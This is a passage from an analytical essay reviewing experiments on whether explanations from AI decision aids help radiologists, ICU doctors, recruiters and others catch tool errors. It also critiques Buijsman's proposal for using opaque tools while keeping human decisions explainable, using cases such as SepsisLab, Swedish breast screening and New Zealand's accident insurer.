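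Heatmaps suit these tasks well because a worker or radiologist can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a scratch or a lesion. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to decide what had caused a patient's breathing to fail, and looking at a marked spot is not enough to determine that.

Heatmaps do not always help with images, however. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases without the tool, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the heatmap last, so they may have already made up their minds. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, and one of those eight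 tested people who were not experts.

### Radiologists who read a model's reasoning

Language models can give doctors an argument in place of a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, using a short description and at least one scan per case. They wrote their diagnoses in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

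A control group of 24 worked without help. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three formats. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
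| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the bare diagnosis, though they were somewhat more likely to follow correct ones (91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90%).

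The reasoning group also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. That extra case is 5 percentage points, so it could account for most of the group's 7.2-point advantage over the group given only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right, doctors who saw the reasoning still did better. But when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right in 94.0% of these cases, compared with 89.6% for those who saw only a diagnosis and 95.8% for those who saw the list. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, the restriction left out the cases where advice mattered most, so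 this result doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. The experiment is good evidence that the way a model presents its advice affects doctors' accuracy, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helps them judge that advice better.

The result for the list is striking because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop searching for a sixth diagnosis because a list of five looks complete. The model alone was more accurate than any of the groups, including the one that read its reasoning.

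### Right and wrong advice about chest X-rays

In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 220 US physicians, most of them still in training. The group included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from "ChestAId", a tool the researchers had invented. Six of the eight suggestions were right. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the suggestion, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

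| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians benefit from correct advice, and the small difference when the advice was wrong could be due to chance. But neither kind of explanation helped many physicians catch an error. Those who saw boxes gave 586 correct answers out of 774, or 75.7%, and would have given 583 if they had accepted every suggestion. Those who saw typical X-rays gave 679 correct answers out of 961, but would have given 723 if they had accepted every suggestion.

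In the study, boxes made physicians agree with the tool more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Because every group received explanations, the study cannot show whether physicians would have done better or worse with the advice alone.

Explanations, like advice, can be right or wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared textual and visual explanations, found that they helped people when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. Explanations full of mistakes made people do worse with right advice, and correct explanations misled them into accepting wrong advice. The latter could happen if an explanation accurately described a shadow on the lung but the tool then named the wrong disease. Spitzer and colleagues, however, found that the correctness of an explanation had little effect on radiologists' willingness to follow a diagnosis.

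*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a more favourable experiment in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In 11 of the studies it discusses, clinicians' trust broadly matched the tool's ability, but three of these still found problems such as overreliance, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

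### Prescribing without an agreed right answer

Doctors treating sepsis often disagree about how much fluid to give, and no test shows who is right. Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive care doctors each read 16 patient descriptions and choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctors also saw what other doctors had prescribed, or a tool's suggestion, either alone or with a simple attribution.

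The tool's suggestion shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with doses for the same patients without it. When the tool also showed an attribution, the average shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation did not make the advice more persuasive. It did not make the advice much less persuasive either, although several doctors remarked that the inputs it listed made no physiological sense. Volunteers could not have made that judgment, and it should have led the doctors to discount the advice.

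The study measures influence, so we cannot tell whether the new doses were better. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later simulation study, addressed this by including some recommendations that the researchers considered unsafe. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the tool's advice. Their first prescriptions varied widely, although everyone had the same information. But those whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

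### Trust, confidence and noticing errors

Many studies of professionals measure trust rather than decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted the tool too little.

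Professionals' opinions of explanations also do not reliably predict the explanations' effects. The doctors in Nagendran's study rated explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely she followed the explained advice. The physicians in Prinster's study were more accurate with one kind of explanation than with the other, but they reported similar confidence in their diagnoses and rated the advice as about equally useful with both. In Spitzer's experiment, the radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful.

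Baum and colleagues expect a decision-maker to compare the tool's reasons with her own. If clinicians do this, they should trust a tool more when its reasons match theirs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found only a very weak correlation (0.087) between this match and trust. But the calculation covered only cases in which the clinician and the tool had reached the same diagnosis, while Baum and colleagues are mainly concerned with disagreements. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* mentions two studies that found explanations more important when the tool's conclusion might differ from the clinician's.

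An explanation can help professionals by lowering their trust in a tool that makes mistakes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about three kinds of explanation from a tool that assesses how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the one that resembled clinical reasoning, although it took the most mental effort. Another let them check individual lesions, and their confidence fell when it exposed the tool's mistakes. The third was an abstract diagram that many found hard to interpret, but it too reduced their confidence when they detected errors in the tool's overall logic. A hospital that chose the explanation radiologists trusted most could therefore end up with one that hides errors.

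### What expertise changes

In Prinster's study, radiologists were better than other physicians at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when they rated its usefulness. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points higher.

The tool's stated confidence also affected the two groups differently. When the advice was right, boxes worked better than typical X-rays for radiologists only if the tool reported low confidence, and for the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-specialists are easily swayed when a tool reports high confidence, while specialists are especially sceptical when it reports low confidence and shows only a typical example.

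Less specialised doctors may gain more from explanations because they have more to learn from them. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which explanations of advice about chest X-rays improved the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists, but not that of radiologists. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse similarly said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. But junior staff are also less able to recognise a bad explanation.

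Experience made less difference in other studies. In Nagendran's study, doctors' years of practice had little connection with how closely they followed the tool. In Spitzer's experiment, both general and specialised radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five diagnoses.

### Recruiters with a more accurate tool

Expertise is useful only if people make the effort to apply it. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, and he could check their judgments because the applications came from a survey that had tested it. Some recruiters had no tool. The others had one that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate, according to Buijsman, and they knew how good it was.

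Recruiters with the 85% tool made worse choices than those with the 75% tool. They spent less time on each application, clicked on less of the available information, and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically.

Dell'Acqua, much like Vasconcelos and colleagues on overreliance, explains this as a choice about whether checking is worth the effort. In a simplified version of his model, the recruiter gains 1 point for a correct choice. Reading an application closely guarantees a correct choice but takes effort, which subtracts 0.2 points.

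| Tool's accuracy | Value of accepting its advice | Value of reading closely | What she does | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | reads | 100% |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.80 | accepts | 85% |

The better tool benefits the recruiter by saving her effort, but her employer gets worse decisions. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they read closely, so the employer's actual loss would be smaller.

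Dell'Acqua did not test explanations, but in this model an explanation that halved the effort of checking to 0.1 would raise the value of reading closely to 0.9, and the recruiter would then check the 85% accurate tool too. An explanation that merely sounded convincing could lead her to check less, because she would think the tool was more accurate than it was.

Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the 75% accurate tool but worse with the more accurate tools, especially the perfect one. They were more likely to think for themselves, which improves decisions only when the tool makes mistakes they can catch, and leads to errors whenever they overrule a perfect tool.

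### Unexplained results in three radiology departments

Experiments show how professionals respond to explanations that researchers have chosen. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists working without explanations. They studied three departments of a large US hospital that used tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and determine the age of children's bones.

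The tools made radiologists in all three departments less certain, because the results often differed from their first judgment and came without reasons. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the results to reconsider their view. They related the tool's results to their own judgments and tried to reconcile the two, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the tool or accepted its result without much thought.

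This supports the claim by Baum and colleagues that an unexplained disagreement leaves a professional unsure what to do. It also shows that professionals can sometimes work through a disagreement without an explanation from the tool. But questioning the results took already overstretched radiologists a lot of time, so an explanation might still help if it made this faster. The study describes how radiologists worked at one hospital, so we cannot infer that the lung specialists' diagnoses were more accurate.

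### How closely the experiments resemble real work

In practice, doctors can know things the tool has no record of, such as the seizure in the sepsis example. Most of these experiments remove that advantage, because a doctor reading a written case cannot examine the patient, ask a relative what happened or wait an hour to see whether a treatment works. Spitzer's case descriptions averaged 55 words. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much explanations could help.

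These experiments may also underestimate overreliance. Prinster's tool was wrong in a quarter of cases, and Jabbour's was biased in half of the cases where it was used. A doctor who has seen a good tool get hundreds of cases right in a row may stop checking it, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with a tool they knew to be accurate, but a single session can't show this. However, doctors may be more vigilant with real patients.

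Some studies try to resemble real practice more closely. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit, and a researcher playing the nurse then asked them what to give the patient for the next hour. Other studies are less realistic. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only correct advice, so it could not detect overreliance.

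It is also uncertain how far results from medicine apply to judges and officials. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy that she was wrong to overrule a tool, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because of a high risk score never finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Even experienced judges therefore have less opportunity to learn when to trust the tool's explanations.

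## Using opaque tools so that the person can still explain the decision

Buijsman thinks somebody must be able to explain the final decision, but that an opaque tool can support that decision as long as its output is not the decision itself or something very close to it. If decision-makers strictly needed adequate explanations, hospitals and public bodies might have to give up opaque tools for high-stakes decisions or replace them with interpretable models, because explanations often fail to help professionals notice a tool's errors. Buijsman does not go that far, although he argues that an accurate tool can still lead to poor decisions.

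A sepsis flag does not meet this condition. It addresses the question the doctor has to decide, so she can only agree or disagree, and if she agrees because of the flag, the flag is the only reason she can give. If a tool suggested a blood test instead, she could interpret the result and cite it as a reason. Buijsman supports the proposal with three cases, but they fit it less well than he suggests.

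### A sepsis tool that suggests tests

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six clinicians at one US hospital about the sepsis alerts in Epic's software. All six ignored the alerts. One emergency physician said that relying on them would put her department three or four hours behind. The software showed how much each factor contributed to a patient's score, but only one of the six knew this. Several said that they couldn't tell from the score what to do next, and one wanted help choosing which tests to order.

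Zhang and colleagues then built SepsisLab, a prototype that recommends laboratory tests. When a result is missing, SepsisLab tries many plausible values and measures how much its prediction varies. It lists the five tests that would reduce this variation most.

In the invented sepsis tool, for example, the patient has 45 points without a lactate reading, and her final score could be anywhere from 45 to 75. Since the tool flags patients at 60, a lactate test would determine whether it flags her. If the result is high, the doctor can consider it alongside what she knows about the patient, including the seizure.

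On old patient records, SepsisLab's model scored 0.79 without any laboratory results, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.89 with about a tenth of the results, chosen by SepsisLab, which was nearly as good as the 0.90 it scored with all of them.

SepsisLab directly predicts the risk of sepsis as well as suggesting hypotheses and tests, although Buijsman says it only does the latter. It displays a risk score, coloured from green to red, for the present and the next four hours. Zhang and colleagues designed the score to resemble Epic's. A doctor who orders a recommended test has therefore already seen the prediction. To follow Buijsman's proposal, a hospital would have to hide the score at least until the doctor had made up her mind, although all six clinicians liked the graph of predicted risk.

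The evidence that SepsisLab helps is also limited. The same six clinicians tried it in sessions of about half an hour, using the records of ten patients. They said they would like to have it, but nobody measured whether their diagnoses improved.

### Breast screening with an independent reader

Buijsman's second case is a much larger study. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a tool read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. None of the three saw the others' results. Since all three read the images, the researchers could compare what different combinations of readers would have found:

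| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists (the usual practice) | 250 |
| One radiologist and the tool | 261 |
| The tool alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the tool | 269 |

One radiologist and the tool found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2023), this combination also led to 4% fewer women being called back for further tests. For every 100,000 women, it would save radiologists 100,000 readings.

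In the trial, if any reader flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Buijsman leaves out this step and writes that a flag from either reader sent the woman to hospital for further testing. The radiologists discussed 6,002 cases and recalled 1,716 women. The first readings were independent of the tool, but the decisions to recall were not, because the radiologists could see the tool's score and its outlines of suspicious areas during the discussions. Even the figure of 250 for two radiologists depends on discussions that the tool may have influenced.

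These radiologists had to decide whether to believe a tool that disagreed with a colleague, and they seem to have been sceptical. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis in which they recalled 4.6% of women whom only the tool had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the tool had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The radiologists may have dismissed too many of the tool's flags, or they may have recalled only the women for whom its evidence was most convincing.

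The case still supports Buijsman on one point. Radiologists who recall a woman can point to a mark on the image and say why it worries them, even if the tool drew their attention to it and they don't know how the tool found it.

Results from other screening studies are mixed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 80,033 Swedish women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that screening with the tool found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44.3%. The difference in detection rates was just short of statistical significance. The tool assisted the radiologist, so the trial provides little evidence about keeping the tool and the radiologist separate.

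*Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a cohort study, found that replacing one radiologist with a tool would reduce readings by 41.4% but also slightly reduce the number of cancers found. The study suggests that radiologists might find more if they could see the tool's findings. If so, keeping the tool's output from the person who decides would mean missing some patients' cancers.

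### Claims that a tool can only accept

The third case, which John Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019, comes from New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation. This public insurer covers everyone in the country for accidental injuries. At the time it received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. It planned to have a tool process each claim in three steps:

1. The tool checks that the claim is complete.
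2. It looks for words that identify a known type of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury.
3. It estimates how likely the claim is to deserve acceptance, using 12 million earlier claims. If the estimate is high enough, the insurer pays. If it is lower but the claim is simple, the insurer still pays.

The tool cannot refuse anyone, and claims that fail a step go to an employee. Buijsman adds that the employee treats these claims as complicated and decides them without the tool's help, and that the insurer ends up paying many of them. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore get an explanation from the person who refused it. Buijsman thinks the automatic approvals need no explanation beyond the tool's reliability, because nobody has reason to contest them.

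But automatic approvals can be unfair to people who do not receive them. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 valid claims, and the second group often describes accidents in words the tool does not recognise. Suppose also that employees accept only 80% of the valid claims they review from either group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The tool accepts | 900 | 600 |
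| Employees accept | 80 | 320 |
| Valid claims refused | 20 | 80 |

The second group loses four times as many valid claims, although the tool refused nobody and the employees treated both groups alike. An employee gives reasons for each refusal, but none of those reasons reveals the pattern. The insurer could find it by comparing acceptance rates, much as Krishnan recommends for detecting discrimination. Buijsman's proposal allows such checks, but they would have to be added to the individual explanations.

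The design also works only if accepting one person does not reduce another person's chance. Suppose Herbert, the recruiter, has ten interview places for 100 applicants. A tool gives eight places to the applicants it ranks highest, which leaves Herbert two places for the other 92. He can explain every rejection he makes, but if the tool is biased against applicants like April, it has in effect already rejected most of them by filling the eight places.

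### Evidence for and against each option

A tool can also leave the decision to a person by giving her evidence without a recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his hypothesis-driven approach, a doctor chooses a diagnosis to consider, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it. She can then examine the alternatives in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a skin cancer tool of this kind that shows evidence for and against several diagnoses of the same image.

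Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure evidence by comparing how common a finding is under different hypotheses:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false) ]

A finding with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and one with a negative weight counts against it. Suppose high lactate is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in other patients, and a normal white blood cell count is a third as common. In natural logarithms, the weights are log 4 = 1.39 and log ⅓ = −1.10, which add up to 0.29. If the two findings are independent, together they multiply the odds of sepsis by 4 × ⅓ = 1.33. A patient who started with a 20% chance of sepsis (odds of 1 to 4) now has a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3).

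The doctor who knows about the seizure can set the lactate's weight to zero. The odds then fall to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%. She can make this correction because the tool lists each finding separately and leaves the conclusion to her.

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the tool's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw evidence for and against each of the three price levels, again without the prediction.

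| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the tool's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave another answer when the tool was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence on all three prices repeated fewer of the tool's mistakes than people who saw its prediction, and took about the same time. Their error score, which also accounts for confidence, was significantly better. But anyone who always claimed to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25, better than the average in every group.

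The tool was also wrong for about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. The third group gave the tool's wrong answer 20.6 percentage points less often than the first, but missed its right answer 6.6 points more often. If everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one, and these rates stayed the same with a better tool, the two effects would cancel out when the tool was right about 76% of the time, since 0.24 × 20.6 and 0.76 × 6.6 are both about 5. If the tool were right more often than that, people would get more answers right with recommendations.

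Miller's paper acknowledges that recommendations may be better when an organisation makes decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort, and recommends it for high-stakes decisions where people have time to explore the options. A doctor treating possible sepsis may not have enough time to do this.

### Options and patients that nobody considers

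Even a tool that makes no recommendation influences which possibilities a person considers. If SepsisLab leads a doctor to order tests for sepsis, she can explain why she chose sepsis over a viral illness, but she may not be able to say why she never thought of a third diagnosis. The tool also ranks tests by how much they would reduce its uncertainty. For the patient who had a seizure, a second lactate test a few hours later might be the most informative, because lactate from a seizure usually falls quickly. But a tool may not suggest that test if it already has a lactate reading and has no information about the seizure.

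Evidence can influence people as strongly as advice. When Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers, those who saw evidence on all three prices relied on it more than the other groups did. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and everyone chose medium, but the true price was high.

Buijsman can partly meet this objection by having the doctor list her own diagnoses before seeing the tool's suggestions. This fits Miller's approach, which starts from the hypothesis the doctor has in mind. She might still miss the right diagnosis, but her list would show what the tool had added.

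Clearing someone is also a decision, and the people nobody flags are harder to protect. In the Stockholm trial, neither radiologist nor the tool flagged 49,579 of the women (89%). Nobody knows how many of them had cancer, because the hospital did biopsies only on women it had recalled. Of the cancers the trial did find, two radiologists working without the tool would have missed 19 that only the tool flagged, and one radiologist working with the tool would have missed eight that only the second radiologist flagged.

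If one of those eight women later asked why the hospital had cleared her, the radiologist could say that she saw nothing suspicious, but nobody could say why the tool had not flagged the image. This loss may be small, since a second radiologist who missed the cancer could not have said much more. For someone in this position, evidence of how many cancers the procedure misses is probably more useful than an explanation. Lång and colleagues' trial therefore has an important main outcome, the number of interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) over two years of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* lists the effect on these cancers in large and diverse populations among the evidence that hospitals still need.

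A tool can also reduce missed cases by checking people whom radiologists have cleared. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study of old mammograms in which a tool flagged the most suspicious images that two radiologists had passed. Many of the women it flagged were later found to have cancer. Offering such women an extra scan would fit Buijsman's proposal well, because the tool would add a test without taking one away. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports on a randomised trial that uses a tool to choose women for an additional MRI.

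The same 2020 study considered letting the tool clear low-risk women without a radiologist looking at their images. That would not fit the proposal, because the tool's output would be the final decision for those women, and the hospital could justify that decision only by the tool's reliability.

### Keeping the person's skill and reasons her own

Buijsman assumes that clinicians will remain skilled at choosing tests, and says that if they don't, they will at least still know how to interpret the results. The second claim is plausible for doctors who already have that skill. But a doctor who has always followed a list of recommended tests may never learn which ones matter, and would struggle to notice a bad list. Zhang and colleagues warn that SepsisLab could make experts complacent, as an accurate tool did with Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Half-hour sessions and a count of cancers can't show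 whether this happens over several years.

Organisations can reduce the risk by giving people regular practice without the tool. The New Zealand insurer's employees would see only claims the tool had not accepted, and might lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. The insurer could also send them a random sample of ordinary claims, without marking which ones the tool would have accepted. This would take more of their time but would show whether the tool was accepting claims it shouldn't.

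The most serious objection is that a person's explanation can seem complete even when the tool heavily influenced the decision. Suppose SepsisLab shows a red score, and the doctor orders a lactate test. The result is slightly raised. She starts treatment and writes "raised lactate, fast heart rate, possible infection" in the notes. All of this is true, and a colleague could check it. But if the score had been green, she might have attributed the same result to the seizure and waited. Her explanation meets Buijsman's standard because it does not mention the tool, yet it leaves out one of her motivating reasons.

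A hospital could test for this by giving similar groups of doctors the same cases with different scores from the tool. If their decisions differed but their written reasons never mentioned the score, those reasons would be an unreliable record of why they acted. The law may also require more than Buijsman does, since where Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies, an explanation that left out the tool would be incomplete.

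Buijsman's proposal can best meet this objection when the person decides before seeing the tool's output, or never sees it. The first readers in the Stockholm trial worked this way, but the radiologists who decided on recalls did not. The insurer's employees would not see a score, but they would know that the tool had not accepted the claim. If the insurer also sent them some claims that the tool would have accepted, receiving a claim would be a weaker sign that the tool had not accepted it.
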